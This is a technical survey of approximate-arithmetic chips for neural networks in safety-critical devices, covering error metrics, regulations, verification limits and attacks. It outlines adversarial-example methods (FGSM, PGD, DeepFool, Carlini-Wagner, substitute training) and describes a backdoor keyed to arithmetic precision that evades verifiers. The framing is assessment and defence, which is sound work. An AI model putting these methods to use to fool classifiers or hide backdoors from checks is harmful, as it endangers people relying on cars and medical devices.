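# Approximate computing hardware in safety-critical AI: security, partial-knowledge attacks and threat models

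## Approximate hardware, neural networks and adversarial examples

Approximate computing means building circuits, memories and programs that deliberately make small errors in some calculations to save energy, chip area or time. The idea goes back at least to a 1960s scheme for multiplying numbers by adding rough logarithms, but *Approximate Computing Survey, Part I* (Leon, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) dates the first systematic efforts to define the field to the late 2000s. Approximate computing suits tasks that tolerate small errors. A viewer does not notice a few wrong pixels in a film, and a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) usually gives the same answer when the numbers inside it change slightly.

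Engineers distinguish the errors of approximate hardware from faults. A fault is unintended, such as a wire stuck at one value or a bit that flips in memory. Approximation errors come from the design, and the designer has accepted them in advance.

Some of the devices that benefit most from approximate arithmetic also do work where a mistake can hurt someone, such as car cameras that recognize road signs and wearable monitors that classify heart signals. Anyone who can alter the input to such a device can try to cause a wrong output. A safety assessor therefore has to consider the errors the hardware makes by design together with the attacker, including one who has a copy of the neural network but doesn't know that the chip's multiplication is approximate.

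### What an accelerator computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers $x_1,\dots,x_m$, multiplies each by a weight fixed during training, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a simple function $\Phi$:

$$y = \Phi\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k x_k + b\Big)$$

A common choice of $\Phi$ replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a network that classifies images, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

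Nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate operation. According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, needs 341 thousand of these operations per image. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into categories, needs 724 million, and the deeper VGG-16 needs 15.5 billion.

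An accelerator is a chip that performs many of these operations at once. *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (2026) describes a typical layout, the systolic array, which is a square grid of processing elements, each with one multiplier and one adder. Inputs move along the rows and weights move down the columns. Each element passes its data to its neighbour, which reduces memory accesses. Google's TPU contains 64K multiply-accumulate units and Samsung's neural processor contains 6K, according to *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022).

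In each element, the multiplier needs much more circuitry and energy than the adder. *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) explains that long multiplication of two $n$-bit numbers produces $n^2$ one-bit products, and that the circuit needs roughly $n^2$ logic gates and adder cells to form and add them. Adding two $n$-bit numbers takes only about $n$ cells. For 8-bit numbers on an older 45-nanometre process, *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) lists 0.20 picojoules for a multiplication and 0.03 for an addition. Any saving in the multiplier also repeats in every element of the grid.

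Multipliers account for only part of an accelerator system's energy use. Armeniakos and colleagues cite estimates that main memory takes between 30% and 80% of it, so halving the power of a chip's multipliers does not halve the power of the whole chip. The case for approximate multipliers is strongest in battery-powered devices that run all the time, and in dense chips where heat is the limiting factor.

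### Ways to approximate

The most common method is reduced precision, or quantisation, in which the chip stores and computes numbers with, say, 8 bits instead of the original network's 32. Armeniakos and colleagues report that 8-bit networks can come very close to the accuracy of 32-bit ones, and that an 8-bit fixed-point multiplication uses 15.5 times less energy than a 32-bit one. Quantisation is now ordinary practice and is easy to confuse with approximate arithmetic. An 8-bit chip with exact multipliers rounds its inputs but multiplies the rounded numbers correctly, whereas an approximate 8-bit multiplier returns a wrong product for some pairs of rounded numbers. Since good exact accelerators already use 8 bits, the fair comparison for an approximate chip is usually an exact quantised one.

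Approximate adders and multipliers are circuits with some of their logic removed. An adder may split a long sum into segments and estimate the carry between them. A multiplier may drop the lowest-order bits, round its inputs to powers of two, add the inputs' logarithms instead of multiplying them, or use simplified adder cells.

Other designs skip some operations. If both numbers in a multiplication are close to zero, a chip can take the product to be zero and leave the multiplier idle. If $\Phi$ turns negative totals into zero, the chip can also omit a neuron's whole sum when a quick estimate suggests the total will be negative. The software equivalent is loop perforation, in which a program skips some iterations of a loop.

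Lowering the supply voltage makes transistors switch more slowly but doesn't change the circuit's logic. Some results are then not ready when the clock ticks, so the chip reads them before they are complete. Running the clock too fast has the same effect. Leon and colleagues call these timing errors, as opposed to the functional errors of a simplified circuit.

DRAM, the usual type of main memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory must keep rewriting it. Relaxed refresh rewrites the bits less often, which saves energy but loses some of them. *Towards Approximate Mobile Computing* (2019) describes a scheme that stores the high-order bits of each pixel in reliable memory and the low-order bits in memory with a slower refresh. Losing a low-order bit changes the pixel's brightness only slightly.

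Whether the errors repeat matters a great deal for security. *Security in Approximate Computing and Approximate Computing for Security* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2020) calls an approximation deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and non-deterministic if the output can vary. It classes reduced precision, loop perforation and simplified adders and multipliers as deterministic, and lowered voltage, overclocking and reduced refresh as non-deterministic.

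A table of 65,536 products completely describes a deterministic 8-bit multiplier. Anyone with that table can reproduce all of the chip's errors in software, either to test the chip or to attack it. No such table exists for a chip running at lowered voltage, because its errors may change between runs. This variation is a problem for attackers, and equally for safety engineers who want to repeat a failed test.

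### How to measure a multiplier's error

For inputs $w$ and $x$, the approximate multiplier returns $M(w,x)$, with error $e = M(w,x) - wx$. The error rate is the share of input pairs for which $e$ is not zero. The mean absolute error is the average of $|e|$. The bias, $\mu$, is the average of $e$, so positive and negative errors cancel. The worst-case error is the largest $|e|$ over all input pairs.

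These measures can rank the same designs in opposite orders. In *TRAM*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a set of 8-bit multipliers from earlier work over all 65,536 input pairs, giving each pair equal weight. The table compares four of them with an exact multiplier, with the mean absolute error converted from a percentage of 65,535 into plain units.

| Multiplier | Power (mW) | Error rate | Mean absolute error | Worst-case error |
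|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0031 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| OPACT_1 | 0.0019 | 23.0% | about 14 | 516 |
| Evo_0AB | 0.0022 | 97.7% | about 37 | 115 |
| Evo_1DMU | 0.0015 | 66.0% | about 426 | 4,084 |
| Evo_GJM | 0.0010 | 74.9% | about 1,011 | 9,124 |

OPACT_1 gives the correct result for more than three quarters of input pairs, while Evo_0AB is wrong on almost every pair. However, the largest error of OPACT_1 is more than four times that of Evo_0AB. An engineer who cares about average accuracy would probably pick OPACT_1, and one who must guarantee a maximum error would pick Evo_0AB.

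Bias deserves separate attention because a neuron adds up many products. Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the error of each product as a random draw with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a sum of $m$ products, the expected squared error is then

$$m\sigma^2 + m^2\mu^2$$

Scattered errors partly cancel when $m$ products are summed, so their contribution to the mean squared error grows with $m$. A constant bias does not cancel, and its contribution grows with $m^2$. One layer of VGG-16 sums 576 products per output. Since $\sqrt{576} = 24$, a bias of $\sigma/24$ per product in that layer contributes as much to the mean squared error as scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$.

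To test the formula, Alahakoon and colleagues injected artificial errors into three ResNet image classifiers and varied their mean and spread independently. Across the range they tried, the share of images with the correct label among the network's top five predictions fell from the high 80s to below 10%, dropping sharply where the formula predicted a large distortion. The derivation assumes that errors within a sum are uncorrelated, which the researchers call a simplification.

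Armeniakos and colleagues describe an evaluation of about 600 approximate multipliers in which variance and root-mean-square error best separated good designs from bad ones. They also describe a simple way to correct bias: a designer who knows the average error can subtract it once by adjusting the constant $b$ in each neuron. The two findings are broadly compatible, since uncorrected bias does the most damage and correcting it leaves only the scatter.

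All of these averages depend on the inputs. A mean over random pairs helps estimate the error in ordinary use, but when an attacker picks the inputs, only the worst-case error gives a guarantee, and a weak one. Even for Evo_0AB, the errors in 576 products could in principle add up to 576 × 115 = 66,240, which is more than the largest product of two 8-bit numbers.

### One circuit worked through: the AMA5 adder

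The full adder is the basic cell in most multipliers. It adds three bits (A, B and a carry-in from the column to its right) and returns two, Sum (worth 1) and Carry-out (worth 2). The fifth approximate mirror adder (AMA5) ignores the carry-in and copies B to Sum and A to Carry-out, without adding them.

*Comparative Study of Approximate Multipliers* (Masadeh, Hasan and Tahar, 2018) compares simulated full adders. The exact adder has 28 transistors, uses 763 nanowatts and has a delay of 244 picoseconds. The approximate adder AMA5 has 8 transistors, which form two buffers that only pass a signal on. It uses 412 nanowatts and has a delay of 150 picoseconds.

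| A | B | Carry-in | Exact Sum | Exact Carry-out | AMA5 Sum | AMA5 Carry-out | Error in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

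Four of the eight rows are wrong, two by +1 and two by −1. AMA5 returns 2A + B instead of the correct A + B + Carry-in, so the error is always A minus Carry-in. The error averages zero over the eight rows, so by that measure the cell has no bias.

An array multiplier performs long multiplication in hardware. AND gates multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, and the circuit arranges these one-bit products into columns worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Adders then sum each column and pass carries to the next. An error of 1 in column $c$ changes the result by $2^c$, so an error matters far more in a high column than in a low one.

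In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, so all four one-bit products are 1. The lowest column holds one product and needs no adder. The next column holds two. For these, an exact adder gives Sum 0 and Carry-out 1, while AMA5 gives Sum 1 and Carry-out 1. The third column holds the last product and the incoming carry. If the designer connects that product to input A, the AMA5 cell gives Sum 0 and Carry-out 1, and the result is 11 in decimal. If the designer connects it to input B, the cell gives Sum 1 and Carry-out 0, and the result is 7. The correct result is 9, so the wiring determines whether the multiplier overshoots or undershoots. In an exact multiplier, this wiring choice doesn't affect the result.

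If AMA5 replaces every adder in the array, the multiplier does no addition, and each output bit is a copy of a one-bit product from an AND gate. Masadeh and colleagues simulated an 8-bit array multiplier with AMA5 for all its full adders. This cut power from 31.4 to 10.7 microwatts, but the result was wrong for 99% of inputs, with a mean absolute error of about 8,240, or 12.7% of the largest possible product. With AMA5 only in the cells that feed the lower half of the result, the multiplier used 22.2 microwatts and was still wrong for 93% of inputs, but the mean absolute error fell to about 101. Because of this difference in error, designers usually leave the high-order columns exact.

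Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020), in *Defensive Approximation*, chose the aggressive option, an AMA5 array, for the fractional part of a 32-bit floating-point multiplier, hoping that its errors would disrupt attacks. In 100 million random multiplications of numbers between −1 and 1, the result was too large in magnitude 96% of the time, and the error tended to grow with the numbers. The AMA5 cell has zero bias on its own, but the multiplier built from it was heavily biased, which nobody could have predicted from the cell's eight-row table alone.

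### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice, or it can be visible but look innocent. For example, one research group fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

Formally, let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ an input that it labels correctly, with $f(x) = l$. An adversarial example for $x$ is an input $x^*$ such that

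$$D(x, x^*) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x^*) \ne l$$

Here $D$ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Some attacks fix $\varepsilon$ and look for any change within that budget that flips the label, while others look for the smallest change that flips it.

Three norms are standard for measuring the size of the difference $\delta = x^* - x$, which has one entry per pixel value. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixel values that changed. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between $x$ and $x^*$, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

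Budgets in different norms are not comparable. A digit image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 produces a change of 784 in $L_0$, 2.8 in $L_2$ and 0.1 in $L_\infty$, while turning a single black pixel white produces a change of 1 in all three. A claim that a network "resists perturbations of 0.1" means little unless the norm is specified.

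The function $f$ in this definition includes the chip's arithmetic, so the same trained weights give different functions on an exact chip and an approximate chip. An input that fools one need not fool the other.

How an attacker finds $x^*$ depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption, but makes it to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box, or partial-knowledge, attacks cover everything in between, such as attacks by someone who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. On approximate hardware, the attacker may not know what arithmetic the device uses. Guesmi and colleagues consider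 an attacker who has the architecture and the weights, perhaps because the network is popular, but does not know that the device runs it on approximate multipliers.

That attacker will probably run the network in ordinary software with exact arithmetic, find an $x^*$ that fools this copy, and present it to the real device. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The device then computes with errors that the attacker never simulated. These errors might ruin the attack, because many methods stop just past the point where the label flips, and a small shift in the scores could flip it back. They might also help the attack, if they have already lowered the score of the correct class before the attacker changes any pixels. In published experiments, arithmetic error has sometimes hindered and sometimes helped an attacker who does not know of it.

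## What safety standards ask for and what approximation changes

Safety-critical products already run neural networks at reduced precision, but other kinds of approximate hardware have barely reached the market. No known product for cars, drones, medical devices or industrial control uses the approximate multipliers from research papers. Chip makers rarely publish their multiplier circuits, so such a product could exist without having been announced.

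### What is on the market

Liu and colleagues count Google's TPU as commercial approximate computing because it uses reduced precision. Nvidia quotes the speed of Orin, its processor for cars and robots, in 8-bit operations, which are also reduced precision. These chips still multiply exactly, so experience with them is weak evidence about approximate multipliers.

The commercial product closest to the approximate multipliers studied in research comes from Tensordyne, a start-up formerly called Recogni. Its chips add logarithms instead of multiplying, and they estimate the logarithms with the Mitchell approximation. Any positive number can be written as $x = 2^k(1+f)$, with $f$ between 0 and 1, and Mitchell's estimate of its base-2 logarithm is $k + f$. For 3, which is $2 \times 1.5$, the estimate is 1.5. To multiply 3 by 3, the circuit adds 1.5 and 1.5 and converts the total back, which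 gives $2^3 = 8$ instead of 9. This shortfall of one ninth is the method's largest relative error. The result is never too large, so the plain method has a bias that builds up when a neuron adds many products.

Tensordyne therefore corrects the estimate. In The Register's *Tensordyne makes a big bet on log math to beat Nvidia*, cofounder Gilles Backhus said that extra circuitry on the new Napier chip brings the accuracy up to that of 16-bit floating point. In an earlier talk, Recogni's *Logarithmic Math in accurate and efficient AI inference accelerators*, the company reported an accuracy loss below 0.1% on large models and about a fourfold saving in area and power. Both are the company's own figures.

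Tensordyne's Napier processor is for data centres, and ServeTheHome's *Tensordyne Napier AI Processor Announced with Logarithmic Math* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the target for first shipments. The company started in driver assistance and later moved to language models, according to XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier Slashes Costs and Boosts Token Rates*. Moyer's *Recogni Delivers One Petaop/s* describes the company's earlier product, a chip that processed four high-resolution camera streams on less than 25 watts, partly because of its unusual arithmetic. No production car is known to have used the chip.

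Analogue in-memory chips are further along. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and apply the input as a voltage, so the current through the cell is the product of the two. Currents on a shared wire add up. Noise and temperature shift the currents slightly, which makes the approximation non-deterministic. The start-up Mythic aimed its first such chip at drones and cameras, according to Electronic Design's *Startup Rolls Out Analog Compute-in-Memory Chip for AI* (2020). SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a newer Mythic device that runs several of the company's chips on less than one watt. A competitor, EnCharge AI, has launched an analogue chip, the EN100, according to Mobility Engineering's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications* (2026).

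The plans for cars are much vaguer. Mythic (2026) announced that it would develop an automotive-grade chip with Honda's research arm for vehicles in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Honda (2026) says it is exploring the technology, and told WardsAuto that the project is research and development.

Approximate multipliers themselves are still at the laboratory stage. For example, *SPARX* (Kumar, Sankhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that has run on a reconfigurable test chip and has a layout for a 28-nanometre process. Its logarithmic multiply-accumulate unit uses 81.5% less power than an exact one. Ullah, Sahoo and Kumar (2025), in *Approximate Arithmetic Circuits Enabling Energy-Efficient Edge Computing*, attribute slow adoption to the need to design approximate circuits separately for each application. Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues, in *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure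 Edge AI*, consider the loss of output quality intolerable in safety-critical applications. They instead propose pairing approximate stages so that each stage compensates for the error of the one before.

### What the rules require

The main functional safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It divides the causes into systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and random hardware failures, such as a transistor that wears out. Engineers calculate a rate for random failures, and the target at the strictest level is less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours of operation.

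Approximation error doesn't fit well as either a random fault or a design mistake, because the designer introduces it on purpose. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds the category of output insufficiencies, for systems that work as built but give answers that are not good enough. A wrong label caused by an approximate multiplier arguably belongs in that category. Deliberate attacks on vehicles fall mainly under another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so the engineers who approve a chip's arithmetic may not be the ones who study attackers.

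In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the version converted to run on the target device, and expects developers to verify both. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 lists model evasion, another name for adversarial examples, among AI security threats.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its Article 15 explicitly mentions adversarial examples. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page in April 2026, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, with measures "where appropriate" against inputs designed to make the model fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*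 (2025) concludes that both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions to performance.

Article 15 does not mention arithmetic, number formats or differences between test and deployment hardware, but its duties apply to the whole AI system, of which the weights are only one part. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. On a natural reading, the provider of a device with an approximate chip must declare the accuracy of the approximate network, even if the development team measured only the exact one.

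An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed these duties and changed how they reach some products.

| Product | How Article 15 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including safety components of electricity and water supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need third-party assessment | Directly, with the check done under medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
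| Machinery | Through new requirements under the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Through vehicle legislation | No date set |
| Aircraft and drones | Future aviation rules must take it into account | No date set |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Moving an old network onto an approximate chip could plausibly count as such a change. A manufacturer can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, where the two laws' requirements overlap.

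### Proofs about a different network

Much of the evidence in a safety assessment comes from tests and proofs that engineers run on ordinary computers. If the product then uses an approximate chip, this evidence is about a different function from the one the product computes.

The problem is clearest in formal verification. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes the label. It does this by showing that the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, cannot fall below zero within that budget. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true.

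Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, defeated such a verifier using only rounding errors. They took a pretrained network that the verifier had certified as robust around certain inputs, and efficiently searched for nearby inputs that contradicted the certificate. The search exploited the verifier's inaccurate model of floating-point arithmetic.

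In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the arithmetic used to run them. One neuron adds $2^{24}$, then 1, then $-2^{24}$. The 32-bit floating-point format cannot store $2^{24}+1$, so the 1 is lost and the total is 0. In 64-bit arithmetic the total is 1. They connected this neuron to a hidden backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. With the backdoor set to respond to 64-bit arithmetic, the network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly at 32 bits and 0.11% at 64 bits.

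Other versions depended on the order in which the hardware added the numbers. One scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten. Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier configurations on their networks, and all ten missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order-dependent ones.

These backdoors require an attacker who designs the network, so the collapse to 0.11% does not predict what happens when a network without a backdoor moves to a new chip. Even then, a proof that assumes one arithmetic guarantees nothing about the network's behavior under another. The discrepancies were also tiny compared with those of approximate multipliers. Rounding to 32-bit floating point changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million, whereas an uncorrected Mitchell multiplication can be off by one part in nine.

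Ordinary quantised chips have a milder form of the same problem, because the 8-bit network they run differs from the 32-bit network the developers trained. But standard software can reproduce 8-bit rounding exactly, so engineers can easily test the quantised version. To test the network on an approximate chip, they need a model of that chip's multiplier, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret.

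### Rare errors and accuracy figures

Designers usually choose approximate multipliers by their average error and by the accuracy of a test network. Kumar and colleagues compared eleven approximate designs this way. They combined three averaged error measures into one index and weighed it against area, power and speed, without considering the worst-case error. Their chosen design lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 87.23% to 84.41%.

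On the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, that is 282 fewer correct labels. The number of images that went from right to wrong is probably higher, because 282 is a net figure and some images may have gone from wrong to right. An assessor would want to see the images that went wrong, because the accuracy figure treats confusing a cat with a dog the same as confusing a truck with a bird. How designers weigh hardware savings against error also matters. Another design in the comparison, AS-ROBA, kept the accuracy at 86.7% while using less than a third of the exact unit's power.

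It takes many test images to find rare errors or rule them out. If a network makes no mistakes on $N$ randomly chosen images, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate on such images is below about $3/N$. To show at this confidence level that dangerous errors occur on fewer than one image in a million, the tester needs about three million images with no dangerous errors. The tester must run them on the approximate chip or an exact simulation of it, and the result holds only for images drawn from the same source.

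### Random faults and chosen inputs

Suppose a car's camera misreads a stop sign on one frame in a billion, when a particular combination of pixel values triggers large multiplier errors. At 30 frames per second, this would happen by chance about once in 9,300 hours of driving, and a single bad frame would probably do no harm. But an attacker who can work out the combination and reproduce it with a sticker makes the car misread the sign in frame after frame, however unlikely the combination is to occur naturally.

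The usual safety analysis of hardware does not cover adversarial examples that work only because of approximation error. Shafique and colleagues divide the threats to AI devices into reliability threats, such as particle strikes and ageing, and security threats, such as manipulated inputs, and list separate countermeasures for each. An adversarial example of this kind does not fit neatly into either category, because the input is malicious but the hardware that turns it into a wrong answer is working as designed.

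A common form of redundancy protects against random faults by running three copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote, since a particle strike is unlikely to hit two copies in the same way. Three identical deterministic approximate multipliers, however, all make the same error on the same input, so they agree on the wrong result and the vote doesn't catch it. Article 15 mentions redundancy as a way to achieve robustness, but copies of the same approximate chip would add almost no protection against an input chosen by an attacker.

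A copy of the network that uses exact multiplication would help more, at least against inputs that fool only the approximate network. Inputs that fool both would still get through. Running the exact copy all the time would cancel the energy saving, but running it occasionally might not. The processor that Kumar and colleagues built can switch between exact and approximate multiplication by changing one bit in an instruction, so a device of that type could repeat a critical classification in exact mode before it acts. The assessor would then have to test both networks and the rule that decides between them.

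### Testing the approximate chip itself

The best reply to these concerns is that deterministic error is at least knowable. Engineers can test the approximate network directly, without reference to the exact one. In one respect this is easier than verifying a network on a graphics processor, where floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. An 8-bit chip with approximate multipliers and exact adders that never overflow gives the same output in whatever order it adds the products, because whole-number sums don't depend on order. Szász and colleagues note that fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, could allow proofs that hold for the deployed network. They also expect a proof to hold on a deterministic system if the verifier follows every detail of the system's arithmetic.

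For an approximate chip, the first of those details is the multiplier's table of 65,536 products. The manufacturer can supply the table, but the engineers should also check it against the finished chip. Checking one multiplier is quick, but an accelerator has thousands, and each needs a check because a manufacturing defect could add to the designed error. The engineers must also know which input receives the weight, since the design may treat the two inputs differently.

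With the table, a verifier can replace exact multiplication by look-up. Suppose a weight is $w$ and the possible inputs within the perturbation budget run from $a$ to $b$. The product then lies between

$$\min_{a \le x \le b} M(w,x) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a \le x \le b} M(w,x)$$

where $M$ is the approximate product. For an exact multiplier, the two ends of the range are enough to find these limits. An approximate one may dip or jump in between, so the verifier has to look up every value from $a$ to $b$, at most 256 of them. It then adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately to get a range for the neuron's total, passes this range through the function $\Phi$, and continues to the next layer. If the lowest possible margin at the end is above zero, no input within the budget can change the label on that chip.

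This method, called interval bound propagation, uses the worst case for every product at once, so the ranges widen from layer to layer. In a deep network they may become so wide that the verifier can prove nothing, even when the network is robust. More refined methods track how the values depend on each other, but they would need to be adapted to irregular multiplier errors. Researchers have only recently begun to verify the arithmetic that actually runs, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), and both of those deal with standard floating-point formats.

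Where proof fails, engineers have to attack the device themselves. They should run the attacks on a simulation of the approximate network that uses the multiplier's product table, then confirm the results on real chips. Engineers can test the multiplier on every possible input, but not the network, because even an input of only 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each has about $10^{1888}$ possible values. A failed attack therefore doesn't rule out that another would succeed.

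The results also have to remain valid as the product ages. Transistors slow down with age, so a chip that met its timing when new may start to make timing errors. These errors vary with age and temperature, and they add to the fixed errors set by the design. Periodic checks against the product table would catch this in a deterministic chip, where any departure from the table is a warning. In a non-deterministic chip, the check needs a tolerance, and as Liu and colleagues point out, tampering may be indistinguishable from normal error.

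Analogue chips and chips run at lowered voltage are harder to certify because noise can change their output. Szász and colleagues define the output of a variable system as the set of all results with a probability above zero, and a proof must cover every one of them. If the noise has no firm upper limit, that set includes wrong labels for every input, so no such proof can succeed. The assessor can at best establish that the probability of error per attempt is small, and an attacker can make many attempts. If a sticker on a sign has an independent 0.1% chance of fooling the chip in each frame, the chance of at least one wrong label over 60 frames is about 6%.

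## Theory: how an attack built with partial knowledge carries over to an approximate chip

In most transfer attacks, the attacker's network and the target have different weights and often different architectures. An attacker who knows everything about the target except the chip's arithmetic has an easier task. The exact and approximate networks that Guesmi and colleagues compared have the same architecture and weights and differ only in the multiplier.

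The attack has four steps:

1. Obtain the network, or train a substitute for it, and run it with exact arithmetic.
2. Compute how the network's loss changes with each pixel of the chosen image.
3. Change the pixels, within the perturbation budget, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Present the changed image to the device.

Most methods repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The chip's errors have no effect until step 4. In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) follow this order in their tests. They build the adversarial examples on an exact network, convert the network to fixed-point numbers, and then swap in approximate multipliers.

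### Building the example on an exact copy

The loss $J(x,l)$ grows as the network gives the correct class $l$ a lower probability. Its gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, has one entry per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Ordinary training software can compute this gradient in one backward pass through the network.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

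$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,l)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, so the step uses the whole budget in the $L_\infty$ norm. With an $L_2$ budget, the attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes work. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If the shifts have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by only √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14.

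Bias in the multiplier's errors accumulates like the chosen shifts, while scatter cancels like the random ones. For scatter to change this neuron's total by 3.9, the typical error per product would have to be about 0.14, but the largest correct product is only 0.05. Unbiased scatter should therefore do little to stop an attacker who uses the whole budget, at least in a single sum like this one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

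$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t,l)\big)\Big)$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, use a budget of 8/255 of the brightness range and up to 20 steps of 1/255 each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better adversarial examples than PGD. The conjecture concerns the network the attacker has, which here is the exact copy.

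Other methods look for the smallest change that flips the label. Write $g(x)$ for the margin. If $g$ were a linear function of the pixels, the shortest way to the decision boundary, where $g = 0$, would be

$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x)$$

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), takes this step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary. On a small MNIST network, its changes were on average a fifth the size of those from the fast gradient sign method.

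The attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treats size and success as one optimisation problem. For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, the quantity to minimise is

$$\|\delta\| + c\,\max\big(g(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\big)$$

The constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far below zero the margin should go. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops as soon as it reaches the boundary.

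PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, even after the label has changed, so it usually ends well past the decision boundary. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary. If the margin starts at 3.0 and falls at a constant rate, DeepFool's 2% overshoot leaves the margin at −0.06.

### Training a substitute

An attacker without the weights needs a substitute network on which to build the attack. The usual method is to collect images, send them to the device, record the labels it returns, and train a network on these pairs until it mostly agrees with the device. In the black-box tests by Guesmi and colleagues, the attacker queries the approximate classifier this way.

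Those labels include the mistakes that the chip's arithmetic causes. A substitute model can probably learn the systematic ones, such as a tendency to confuse two classes, even if its owner never finds out that the multiplier is approximate. The substitute is much less likely to reproduce the irregular errors in individual multiplications.

Hao and colleagues train a substitute in the opposite direction, for an attacker who has extracted an 8-bit network from a device and wants a stand-in for the 32-bit original. The attacker starts from publicly available weights and trains a 32-bit network to match the 8-bit network's outputs on 12,811 images, a technique called distillation.

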